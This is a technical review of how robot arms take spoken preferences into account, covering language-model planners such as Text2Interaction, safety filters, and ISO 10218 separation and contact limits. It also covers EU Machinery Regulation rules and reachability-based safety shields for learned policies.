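Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, use a language model (a version of GPT-4) to plan whole tasks, such as handing someone a screwdriver with the handle towards them. The model receives the person's instruction, a description of the scene, a list of the robot's skills and a few worked examples. Its answer takes about 29 seconds on average and has three parts:

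1. A sequence of skills, such as picking up the screwdriver and then handing it over.
2. A preference function for each skill, which is a short program that scores a possible action from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the request.
3. A choice of safety controller and its settings, which determine how fast the arm may move and whether it may touch the person.

For "place the object left of the blue box", the preference function measures how far left of the box the object would end up. The score rises linearly from 0 at the box's position to 1 at 10 cm. A function for "not so close to my face" might similarly rise from 0 at 30 cm from the face to 1 at 60 cm.

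The ready-made functions available to the language model give the positions of objects before and after a skill, but not during it. A score built only from these functions would be perfect for a motion that ends 60 cm from a person's face, even if the gripper passed 10 cm from it on the way.

A planner then fills in the details, such as where to grip the screwdriver. For each skill, a separately trained network estimates the chance Q that the action will work. The planner treats the preference score F as the chance that the action will please the person. It tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest product:

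Q₁F₁ × Q₂F₂ × …

If every plan scores zero, the sequence of skills was probably wrong. The system then prompts the language model for several candidates for only the next skill, selects the best one and replans from there.

### Why multiply instead of add

Many earlier systems used a weighted sum of the two scores, which can go wrong. In an invented example, Plan A grips the screwdriver by its very tip, which leaves the whole handle free but will probably fail. Plan B grips it further up and leaves part of the handle free.

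| Plan | Chance it works | Chance it pleases | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The sum favours plan A, although the person would get what they asked for only one time in ten, compared with one time in four under plan B.

No weighting of the sum makes plan B win if there is also a plan C, which always works but never pleases the person because it hands over the screwdriver tip first. Plan B beats plan A only if success counts more than 1.25 times as much as pleasing the person, and it beats plan C only if success counts less than pleasing them. Counting the chance of success twice, for example, gives plan A 1.20, plan B 1.50 and plan C 2.00. Multiplying instead gives plan C a score of zero, so plan B wins without any weights to tune.

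The product is only as reliable as the scores that go into it. The language model generates the preference scores from the wording of the request, and nobody has checked them against how often people are pleased. The product also leaves out the risk of injury, which Thumm and colleagues leave to the safety controller.

### The user study and the simulations

Thumm and colleagues had 18 people, 16 of whom had experience in robotics, take a screwdriver from a robot arm. The main comparison was between their system, given a prepared instruction to point the handle towards the person, and an earlier planner that checks only whether a plan will work. Of the participants, 94% preferred the new system, and 83% agreed that it took account of their preferences.

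Since the baseline had no information about the handle, the 94% mostly shows that people like to receive a screwdriver handle first. The last stage is a better test of the language model, because participants gave instructions in their own words. Of the 18 participants, 12 preferred the resulting personal version to the prepared one, but a result at least this high would occur about 12% of the time if they had chosen at random. The personal version also always came last, when participants had had the most time to get used to the robot.

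The researchers also simulated 15 tasks in which a robot rearranged objects. They ran each task with three sets of worked examples, and the language model wrote working preference functions all 45 times. The system completed the tasks at least about as often as the baselines, and its preference scores were about twice as high. One baseline added the scores instead of multiplying them. However, the preference scores came from functions the researchers had written by hand, and the simulated tasks had no person near the robot.

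The system had most trouble with vague requests, such as placing an object "as far left of the table as possible", which can reasonably mean several things. It also failed when a request was unlike any of the worked examples. When given the screwdriver handover as a worked example, it could handle a request for an ice cream, but not one to fold a piece of paper into a square. In such cases, the language model tends to make up a preference function instead of returning none. This is worse than an error message because the planner optimises a made-up function just as it would a correct one.

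### If the language model picks the wrong mode

In this system, words only select among the settings of a controller that the researchers built to meet published safety standards. A badly written preference function can therefore make the arm hand over the screwdriver the wrong way round, but it cannot make the arm exceed the limits of the selected mode.

The controller has three modes. In the stopping mode, the arm always comes to a halt before a person can touch it. The contact mode lets the arm keep moving slowly near people. The compliant mode makes the arm yield, which keeps contact forces low. For people who work with the arm, there are also three groups of settings:

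| Setting | Maximum joint speed | Maximum speed at contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 0.25 rad/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Intermediate | 0.4 rad/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Expert | 2.0 rad/s | 0.20 m/s |

With only these settings, a request for "slower" can have very different effects. One step down from expert cuts joint speed by 80%, and the next step cuts it by 38%.

Thumm and colleagues describe two acceptable responses to a person who says "I do not want to get hit by the tip of the screwdriver". The language model can select the stopping mode, so that the arm stands still before any contact, or it can select the contact mode and write a preference function that keeps the tip pointing away from the person.

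The stopping mode protects the person even if the preference function is wrong. In the contact mode, the controller still limits the speed, but only the preference function keeps the tip away from the person. If that function is faulty, the tip could touch a person who had asked for no contact, at up to 0.15 m/s with the intermediate settings.

Even slow contact can injure a person, depending on what touches them and where. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed contact mode that limits the energy of each part of the robot according to the body part it could hit, and lowers the limit if the person could be trapped. The paper also cites experiments in which sharp edges damaged skin at contact levels that a draft standard permits. Using the same speed limit for a sponge and a screwdriver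 gives much weaker protection.

It is unknown how often a language model would choose the wrong mode. In the Text2Interaction experiments, the researchers fixed the skill sequence and controller settings in advance, and in the user study the participants chose the settings themselves. Half chose intermediate, half chose expert and none chose beginner. The results are therefore evidence only about the preference functions. Until someone measures the error rate, a programmer could restrict the language model's most dangerous choices, for example with a fixed rule that allows only the stopping mode when the gripper holds something sharp.

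### Telling a general robot policy how to move

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that receives camera images and an instruction and produces the motion. It has no separate planner or list of settings, so a word like "slowly" changes the motion only if the network has learned to respond to it. According to *TempoVLA* (2026), such a network normally copies the speed of the demonstrations in its training data.

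In *TempoBridge*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this with π0.5, a widely used model of this kind. When they gave it instructions containing "quickly" and "slowly", the motion meant to be fast was faster than the one meant to be slow in 52.6% of cases, hardly better than chance. They then added a small module that detects words about speed inside the network and multiplies the arm's movements by 1.3 or 0.7. This raised the figure to 89.7%.

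The module also recognised "at a slower pace", a phrase the researchers had not used to build it, 95% of the time. But it recognised "carefully" as a request to slow down only 57.9% of the time, and people may well use that word when an arm is near their face. Even when the module works, it only scales the speed the network had planned, so a robot told to move "slowly" can still move too fast.

Instructions about direction work no better. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated simulated tasks that five such models had failed, both with a correction, such as to move lower or further left, and with the opposite correction. The arm ended up further in the requested direction in 53.5% of cases, when chance would give about 50%. After the models were trained on descriptions of each part of a movement, this rose to 84.4%.

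This training did not help robots approach an object from the side they were told to. In one task, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction told the robot to approach from the other. No model followed the instruction in any successful run, even after the extra training. This is probably partly because the gripper failed the test if it passed over the barrier at all, and partly because only about one in 530 of the descriptions in the extra training mentioned an approach side. A worker who asks such a robot to come from the left therefore can't rely on it to do so.

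### Putting the safety limit into words

Separate software can enforce a safety instruction that a model fails to follow. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) do this for mobile robots in *From Words to Safety*. A language model translates each instruction into a short form with fields for the object, distance to keep, maximum speed and maximum turning speed. Cameras locate the object, and a safety filter changes any command that would break the new limit or cause a collision.

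The researchers tested the filter in simulated homes and gardens. Given instructions such as "move slowly near the sofa", the robot obeyed from start to finish in 93% of runs, compared with 17% when the filter only prevented collisions. When told to keep a distance, it obeyed in all ten runs but reached its goal in only eight. Given vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", it committed no violations in ten runs but reached its goal in only six. The simulated sensors were perfect and nothing else moved, so the filter would probably do worse near a worker's moving head. The filter looks only a short time ahead and tests a sample of possible motions, so it gives no formal guarantee.

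In 60 attempts to translate 12 instructions, the language model produced the correct limits 52 times and a request for clarification the other eight times. A programmer can also read the completed form and see that "near" has become, say, 50 cm.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a neural network to enforce the instruction directly on a robot arm, without first turning it into numbers a person could check. When the arm had to carry a block past objects it had been told to avoid, the network reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but it also reduced the share of completed tasks from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, which could be chance in 50 runs. These collision rates are far too high for use near people.

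Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether 11 existing vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could judge from pictures of a robot whether it had broken a stated rule. The model with the best overall accuracy missed 44% of the violations. In one example from the paper, π0.5 was told not to hit or grasp any object, but it tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

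### People may not notice a misunderstanding

A robot's misunderstandings matter more when people can't notice and correct them, and a study by Wang and colleagues suggests that they often can't. Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 used both the study's system and a version that paused after each command but then carried on unchanged. People noticed that the robot had ignored them when it was scratching the wrong spot. But when it washed their arm, they rated the task about as successful with the unresponsive version as with the real one, and some said they had felt the pressure change, though the robot had not adjusted it.

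Small changes in speed or distance could go unnoticed in the same way. A worker who says "not so close" and sees the arm pause may assume that it will now stay farther away.

The full system responded to 17% of remarks with a spoken question and to the rest by saying what it was about to change. People found it easier to tell what had changed than with a version that obeyed silently, and all of them preferred the version that spoke. However, the same language model writes both the change and the reply, so a misunderstanding could appear in both. It would be safer to generate replies such as "I will now stay 40 cm from your face" from the numbers that the controller actually uses.

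### Adding a restriction and relaxing one

"Slower" adds a restriction on the robot's motion, while "you can come closer" relaxes one. Wrongly relaxing a restriction is more dangerous because the robot may hit someone, whereas wrongly adding one usually wastes time.

Feng and colleagues' filter requires every motion to satisfy its basic collision limits and all active instructions, so an instruction can add restrictions but cannot permit a motion that the basic limits forbid. For speed, this works like Kirschner and colleagues' lowest-speed rule, so a worker's words can lower the limit but never raise it.

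Wang and colleagues let people ask for faster motion, and participants made the feeding robot three to four times as fast as its cautious starting speed. But no single request can change the speed by more than a factor of three, and no request can push the tip of the arm past 0.1 m/s. In Text2Interaction, by contrast, switching from beginner to expert raises the limit itself, from a contact speed of 0.05 m/s to 0.20 m/s. That allows 16 times the energy for the same moving mass, so a misheard word should not be enough to trigger the switch.

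Adding restrictions can also cause problems. When two forbidden objects stood close together, Tabbara and colleagues' filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. Similarly, an arm at a bench that is told to keep away from the worker's face might move closer to their hands. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a robot that keeps its safety rules as text and adds new ones as it identifies them. If enough rules accumulate, they may leave the robot no permitted motion.

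The software must then determine which requests the robot may break. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), on caregiving robots, separates hard limits, such as keeping 10 cm from a person while cutting with a knife, from preferences that the robot may set aside when it cannot meet them safely. "Not so close to my face" could be either, so the robot should ask which the person means. When space is tight, the arm may still come close if the request is a preference, but it will stop and wait if the request is a hard limit.

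Some ways of relaxing a restriction are easy to overlook. "Undo that" removes a restriction, and so does a program that deletes old instructions to make room for new ones. Feng and colleagues cap the number of active instructions, so a programmer has to decide what happens when the list is full. Refusing the new instruction and telling the worker is safer than silently deleting the earlier instruction about their face.

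## Physical limits on speed and distance in standards and law

A worker's instructions or a learned reward function can make a robot arm move closer and faster, so separate limits must determine when it stops. For industrial robots, most of these limits come from ISO 10218, an international standard in two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper, the parts it carries and the bench where people work. The distinction matters because the same light arm may be harmless holding a sponge but dangerous holding a knife.

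The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Most of the detailed rules for robots that share space with people had been in a separate 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The new edition incorporates it, according to *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (The Robot Report, 2025). Buyers may still be confused, because ISO's page for part 2 (ISO, 2025) describes ISO/TS 15066 as a document that complements the standard. The United States has adopted the new text as R15.06-2025, according to *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025).

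### Three ways to share a space

*The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, lists three types of collaboration in the 2025 edition: speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and hand-guided control, in which a person steers the arm with a hand-operated device.

The earlier edition had a fourth type, in which the robot stopped whenever a person entered its workspace and resumed when they left. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues compared this with speed and separation monitoring on three separate days. The robot spent 36% less time stopped when it could slow down instead. People felt safer as they gained experience with both methods, but they came to understand the robot's movements better only with speed and separation monitoring.

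A speed limit protects people only if the controller applies it. Designers give each safety function a performance level, from a to e, that limits how often it can fail dangerously. Level d, for example, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation on average. The old edition required level d for nearly all safety functions. The new edition gives each function a default level, which designers can change if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

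The default level is d for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects a person, and c for the emergency stop button, which is only a backup. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard form a new class and usually need only level b. It would be hard to show that a program that learns from a worker's pushes or remarks meets the failure rate for any of these levels, which is a good reason to keep the limits in separate software.

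ISO 10218 also requires a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to 250 mm/s or less. An arm may move faster than this near people if it keeps enough distance, and it may have to move more slowly if it could trap a hand.

### The required separation distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must keep at least this distance from a person:

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z₁ + Z₂

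Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time before the arm starts to brake, Tₛ is the time it then takes to stop, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. The intrusion allowance C covers how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it. Z₁ and Z₂ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

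Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, calculated the distance for a UR5, a common collaborative arm. They assumed that the person moves at up to 0.8 m/s and the arm at up to 0.3 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. The last column shows the same calculation with the person's speed set to 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption when the system does not track it.

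| Term | Calculation | Person at 0.8 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's travel until the arm has stopped | vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) | 18.4 cm | 36.8 cm |
| Arm's travel before braking | vᵣTᵣ | 2.4 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Arm's travel while braking | ½vᵣTₛ | 2.3 cm | 2.3 cm |
| Intrusion allowance | C | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| Position errors, person and robot | Z₁ + Z₂ | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Required distance | Sum | 35 cm | 53 cm |

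The arm travels less than 5 cm. Most of the distance comes from the person's movement and the allowances, so better tracking of people can reduce it more than better brakes can.

The factor of ½ in the braking term assumes that the arm slows at a constant rate. If it kept its full speed until the last moment, it would travel 4.5 cm instead of 2.3 cm. An error in the stopping time matters more, because the person keeps moving until the arm stops. An extra 0.1 seconds adds about 10 cm at the lower walking speed and 18 cm at the higher one. Zhang and colleagues took their 0.15 seconds from the manufacturer's data for a medium speed, and an arm moving fast or carrying a heavy load can take longer to stop.

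The reaction time Zhang and colleagues used looks too short for their own equipment, although they call their distance conservative. Their camera tracked the hand only ten times a second, so a movement that began just after one measurement could go undetected for 0.1 seconds. Adding this delay to the reaction time raises the required distance to 46 cm, or 72 cm for an untracked person. The assumed speed of 0.8 m/s is also low for a startled worker; Tusseyeva and colleagues allowed for 2 m/s in their bench experiment.

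The arm in the experiment did not keep the calculated distance either. Its controller pushed it away from the hand as if by a spring. Five people tried each of five settings, and the closest approach averaged between 20 and 30 cm. In trials of just over a minute, the arm spent an average of 0.5 to 4.6 seconds inside the 35 cm limit. Stronger and longer-range springs reduced the violations but did not eliminate them. The researchers measured from the tip of the arm to the hand, so the true separation distance may have been smaller.

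### How fast the arm may move at each distance

A planner needs the formula in reverse, to find the highest speed that a given distance allows. If the UR5 always brakes at the rate these figures imply (2 m/s²), a slower arm also stops sooner, and the required distances are:

| Arm's speed | Person at 0.8 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (about to start) | 18 cm | 25 cm |
| 0.1 m/s | 23 cm | 34 cm |
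| 0.3 m/s | 35 cm | 53 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 49 cm | 75 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 91 cm | 138 cm |

In the earlier bench example, the direct path came within 20 cm of the worker's hands and the detour stayed 50 cm away. At 20 cm, the arm could move at only 0.03 m/s if the worker's hands never moved faster than 0.8 m/s, and would have to stay still if they could move at 1.6 m/s. On the detour, it could move at 0.52 m/s in the first case and 0.27 m/s in the second. The direct path would therefore no longer be faster, whatever the worker preferred. The startle limit of Kirschner and colleagues allows 0.33 m/s at 20 cm, so it would make no difference here.

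Handovers are awkward under this method because the arm has to stop short and let the person reach for the object. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (Sandrini, Faroni and Pedrocchi, 2025) describes scheduling software that reduces the slowdowns. The software learns which robot tasks take longer while the worker is doing a particular job, and avoids those combinations. This shortened the work by up to 18% and increased the average distance between robot and person.

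### From a force limit to a speed limit

Power and force limiting permits contact, so its limits depend on whether the body part that the arm touches can move away. In transient contact, the arm pushes a hand or shoulder that is free to move. In quasi-static contact, it clamps the body part against something, such as the bench. Both kinds of contact have limits on force, which matter most for broad or padded surfaces, and on pressure, which matter most for edges and corners.

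ISO/TS 15066 explained how to convert such a limit into a speed. It treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. When robot and body part collide at relative speed v, the energy that goes into compressing the spring is ½μv², where μ combines the two masses:

μ = 1 / (1/m_body + 1/m_robot)

For the robot, the specification counts half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. A spring compressed with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

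v = F / √(μk)

For a hand, the specification gives a mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N, which doubles to 280 N if the hand is free. Suppose an arm has 14 kg of moving parts and carries 1 kg, so that it counts as 8 kg. The combined mass is then 0.56 kg, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(0.56 × 75,000), or about 1.37 m/s. The same calculation for other cases gives:

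| Contact | Mass of body part | Stiffness | Force limit | Permitted speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand, free to move | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 1.37 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.69 m/s |
| Hand, clamped against the bench | Cannot move | 75 N/mm | 140 N | 0.18 m/s |

The chest value is lower because the chest is heavy and doesn't move out of the way as easily as a hand. The clamped value is a rough estimate that treats the hand as fixed and ignores the continued push of the motors, so a real application would need measurements. The robot's mass affects the limit far more when the hand is clamped. If the arm counted as 16 kg, the limit for a free hand would hardly change, but the limit for a clamped one would fall to 0.13 m/s.

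Sharp edges lower the permitted speed further. If a sharp part reaches the pressure limit at a quarter of the permitted force, the permitted speed also falls to a quarter, or 0.34 m/s for the free hand and less than 5 cm/s for the clamped one. A programmer can often gain more speed by padding the gripper or leaving space between the arm's path and the bench than by changing the controller.

### Where the contact limits come from

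The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz in which experimenters pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the pressure at which pain began. The force limits come from a review of research on minor injuries such as bruises. The doubling for transient contact rests on evidence that people can tolerate at least twice as much force if it is brief.

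ISO/TS 15066 acknowledged that its pressure limits came from a single study and might change. It set each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded pain thresholds, which implies that most of the volunteers felt some pain at that pressure. The volunteers were also healthy and expected the probe. The limits therefore do not guarantee painless contact, and they are even less of a guide to comfort. A robot that bumped a worker's arm every half minute, at a pressure just below the limit, could comply and still be intolerable to work with.

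The specification required designers to prevent contact with the face and other sensitive parts of the head wherever reasonably practicable. At a bench where people lean over their work, this may rule out robot paths that would be acceptable if the robot could touch only their hands.

### Robots outside the factory

ISO 10218 does not cover service robots or places open to the public. It covers an arm mounted on a mobile platform, but not the hazards of the platform's movement. A delivery robot in a hospital corridor therefore needs a different standard, even if it has the same arm as a factory robot.

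For many such robots, that standard is ISO 13482. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will cover service robots in both personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots. It also addresses the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft in 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025. ISO's catalogue lists it as still in the approval phase, so designers should check whether the new edition has come out before relying on the old one.

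The boundary between the two kinds of robot may also blur. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft from April 2026, is to set out requirements common to both. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace where public access is barred or restricted, so the distinction depends on who can be present rather than what the robot looks like.

### What European law adds

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the European Commission has listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 as harmonised standards since 7 September 2026, so authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows them meets the legal requirements they cover. But this listing is under the old Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) replaces on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions'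 *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction changed this date from 14 January. Sellers may continue to supply products placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027.

The regulation requires manufacturers to address psychological stress. Its section on moving parts requires measures against both dangerous contact and stress from interacting with the machine, and these measures must suit how people and the machine share the space. Its section on ergonomics requires manufacturers to eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress or reduce them to the minimum possible.

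Several of the ergonomic principles match the experimental findings. One is to avoid "a machine-determined work rate", which participants in Gervasi and colleagues' study disliked. Another is to leave enough space for the operator's body to move. A third is that machines with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, communicate what they will do and why in a way that operators can understand.

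### What a robot may not learn

Under the regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

If a program learns that a worker never objects when the arm passes 20 cm away, it may use that path more often where the safety system permits, but it may not reduce the required separation distance to make the path possible. A self-evolving control system also must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, so the manufacturer has to include room for any learned detour in that space from the start.

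It must be possible to correct such a machine at all times. Its software-based safety system must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for a year. After an accident, the data could help investigators find out whether the arm came too close because of a wrong measurement or a wrong limit.

Stricter rules apply if the safety function itself learns. An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If such a system is built into a machine, only the system needs this assessment, not the whole machine. The rule could cover a learned person detector that decides when to stop the arm, but should not cover a program that only ranks safe motions by how much a worker likes them. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the rule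 covers a neural network that no longer changes after training.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, changes how these rules fit with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the change is meant to spare manufacturers from assessing the same AI safety component under both laws. The technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation through further acts that must apply by 2 August 2028, so the detailed requirements for robots with learned safety functions are still to come.

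The amendment's introduction also clarifies that an AI system intended solely for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function. Most preference learning seems to fit this description. The screwdriver example from *Text2Interaction* is less clear, because a preference function is hard to describe as a convenience if the manufacturer relies on it to keep the tip away from people.

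### No number for comfort

The Machinery Regulation does not specify a distance or speed at which people feel comfortable near a robot. The ISO 10218 limits described here are meant to prevent injury, either by keeping the arm away from people or by restricting how hard it can touch them. They set a minimum for physical safety, but motions that meet the same limits can still differ in how safe they feel, so a designer has to choose among them.

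The duty to reduce stress to "the minimum possible" does not settle the choice of speed and distance either, since the regulation gives no scale for measuring stress and no level that counts as low enough. Slowing the arm does not always help, because people in several experiments disliked robots that were slow or hesitant. A manufacturer could support its choice by having the intended users rate different speeds and distances while doing their own work, but the regulation does not prescribe such a test.

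The regulation also leaves unclear how far the duty extends to people who only pass by. The ergonomic requirements protect the operator, defined as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A colleague who meets a mobile robot in a corridor does none of these. The section on moving parts mentions stress without limiting it to operators, so it may cover that colleague, but it does not specify how much room the robot should leave.

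## Checking a learned motion before and during execution

Before the arm starts a learned motion, software can test the whole planned trajectory and reject it if any part breaks a limit. During the motion, a safety filter can test each command before it reaches the motors.

Checking in advance works well for fixed obstacles and the robot's own limits. In the bench example, a planner can confirm before the 6-second detour starts that the arm will miss the shelf, keep its joints within their range and stay below its top speed. The worker's position is harder to plan for, because a person who can move at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 9.6 m by the end of the detour. If the planner has to allow for all those positions, it will reject every useful motion. If it assumes that the worker's hands will stay near the housing, it will approve the detour, but that approval no longer holds once the worker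 reaches for a dropped screw.

Some learned policies also produce no complete trajectory to test before the robot moves. For example, a neural network may use each new camera image to choose only the next fraction of a second of motion. The robot therefore needs a second check that runs during the motion and covers only the time the robot would need to stop. The advance test is still useful because it rules out paths on which the second check would keep interrupting the arm.

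### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich has worked with Aaron Pereira, Jakob Thumm and others on a check of this kind. It uses reachability analysis, which calculates every position that a person or robot could reach within a given time, however unlikely. In the version that Pereira and colleagues tested, the software repeats these steps in every control cycle, about every 2 milliseconds:

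1. It takes the next short step of the planned trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest.
2. It calculates the space that the arm would sweep through during the step and the braking.
3. It calculates everywhere the person could be by the time the arm has stopped.
4. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm takes the step and keeps the new braking manoeuvre in reserve. If they do overlap, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in the previous cycle.

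The older braking manoeuvre is still safe even though the person has since moved, because the software's check allowed for every movement the person could make before the arm came to rest. An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a verified way to stop.

The software represents the person with simple shapes to keep the calculation fast. Spheres enclose the hands, and capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) enclose the lower arms, the upper arms, and the torso and head together. The software enlarges each shape by the distance a person could cover at 2 m/s before the robot stops. Measuring and processing took up to 12 milliseconds and stopping took up to 174, so the shapes grew by up to 37 cm in every direction. When a hand is 40 cm away, a motion can fail the check if the robot arm is heading towards the hand but pass if it is moving away.

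When someone is fairly close, the check passes and fails in quick succession, so the arm slows down instead of stopping. It never leaves its planned path, which suits learned preferences. For example, if a worker has taught the arm to come from the left, it still does, only later. The researchers also suggest that a fixed path makes the arm easier to predict.

When the researchers compared the reachability check with a fixed stop zone, the two groups felt about equally safe after one trial. After 12 trials, the 13 people with the fixed zone felt safer than the 15 with the reachability check. Six of the 15 said they needed more time to adapt to the robot, compared with one of the 13. The researchers suspect that people preferred the fixed zone because the robot stopped earlier and farther away. The reachability check saves time by letting the arm continue until the last safe moment, which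 may be why people found it less reassuring.

### A shield around a learned policy

The same check can also be applied to a policy that nobody has verified. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, trained a simulated arm by trial and error to reach target positions beside a person. The policy chose a new intermediate goal every 200 milliseconds, and the safety check ran every 4 milliseconds. If the policy chose a dangerous goal, the arm braked on the way there.

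The arm used much harder braking for these stops than for its ordinary movements. The published limits on joint acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) show why:

| Braking | Maximum deceleration | Maximum jerk | Time to stop from 2 rad/s | Distance a person covers at 2 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary limits | 2 rad/s² | 15 rad/s³ | 1.13 s | 2.3 m |
| Emergency limits | 10 rad/s² | 400 rad/s³ | 0.23 s | 0.45 m |

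If the arm could only stop gently, it would have to start braking from full speed when a person was more than 2 m away. To work at full speed any closer, it must be able to stop abruptly, which may be unpleasant for someone sitting beside it.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield with a recording of a person who walks to a table and uses a wrench, varying the person's position and timing. With randomly placed goals, the unshielded policy caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of runs, and the shielded one caused none. Both reached about 65% of their goals. In a second experiment, the person stood in the way of the shortest path. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. The unshielded one did not, and still collided in about a quarter of runs in the second half of training.

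Even with the shield, about 10% of the runs with random goals ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary arm. The researchers count this contact as safe because the arm was at rest. That is reasonable for a blunt gripper, but a stationary blade can still cut someone's hand.

Thumm and colleagues later extended the check in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* to allow contact while the arm is moving. Their software uses the same reachable regions to work out whether the arm could trap a hand against the table or between two of its own parts. For a hand touched by an edge, the energy limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move and 0.02 joules if it could be trapped. Their arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point they used for collision tests, so the formula v = √(2E/m) gives speed limits of 0.42 m/s for a free hand and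 0.10 m/s for one that could be trapped.

This lets the robot complete much more of its planned motion. The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving in screws, and simulated an arm moving around them. The arm completed 93% of its planned motion with the version that allowed contact, 59% with a version that always stopped before contact, and 7% with a fixed stop zone. With a real arm, the first two versions completed 94% and 56%.

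The contact version also assumes that people do not actively move into a harmful contact, which would mean that the speed of a collision never exceeds the robot's own speed. If a worker flinches towards the arm, the collision can have many times the permitted energy. The version that always stops first does not need this assumption because it already allows for a person moving towards the arm.

### Limiting the closing speed

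A control barrier function is a simpler way to filter commands. It is a number h that is positive while the robot is in a safe state and zero at the boundary. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that the programmer chooses. As the robot nears the boundary, h may shrink only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. For an arm near a person, h can be the current distance d minus a minimum distance d_min. If v is the speed at which the gap closes, the condition becomes

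v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α = 1.5 per second, a distance of 0.5 m and a minimum of 0.3 m, the limit on approach speed is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 m/s. If a learned policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the worker's hand, the filter reduces that to 0.3 m/s and leaves any sideways motion unchanged. If the hand stays still, each halving of the distance beyond 0.3 m takes at least 0.46 seconds. If the hand is already nearer than 0.3 m, the limit is negative and the arm has to back away.

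Some factory installations use a similar rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells where the permitted speed rises linearly from zero at the edge of a protective field to normal speed at the edge of a larger warning field.

This simple rule ignores the time the arm needs to brake. Programmers also often apply it to the robot's speed alone, as if the person were standing still. If a hand approached at 1.6 m/s from 0.5 m away, the arm would have to retreat at 1.3 m/s to keep the closing speed at 0.3 m/s, and most arms could not change direction in time. The table compares the speeds the rule allows with the separation distances they require under speed and separation monitoring, using the earlier UR5 figures and a person who may approach at 1.6 m/s:

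| Current distance | Speed the rule allows | Distance required at that speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cm | 0 | 25 cm |
| 40 cm | 0.15 m/s | 39 cm |
| 50 cm | 0.30 m/s | 53 cm |
| 70 cm | 0.60 m/s | 87 cm |
| 90 cm | 0.90 m/s | 124 cm |

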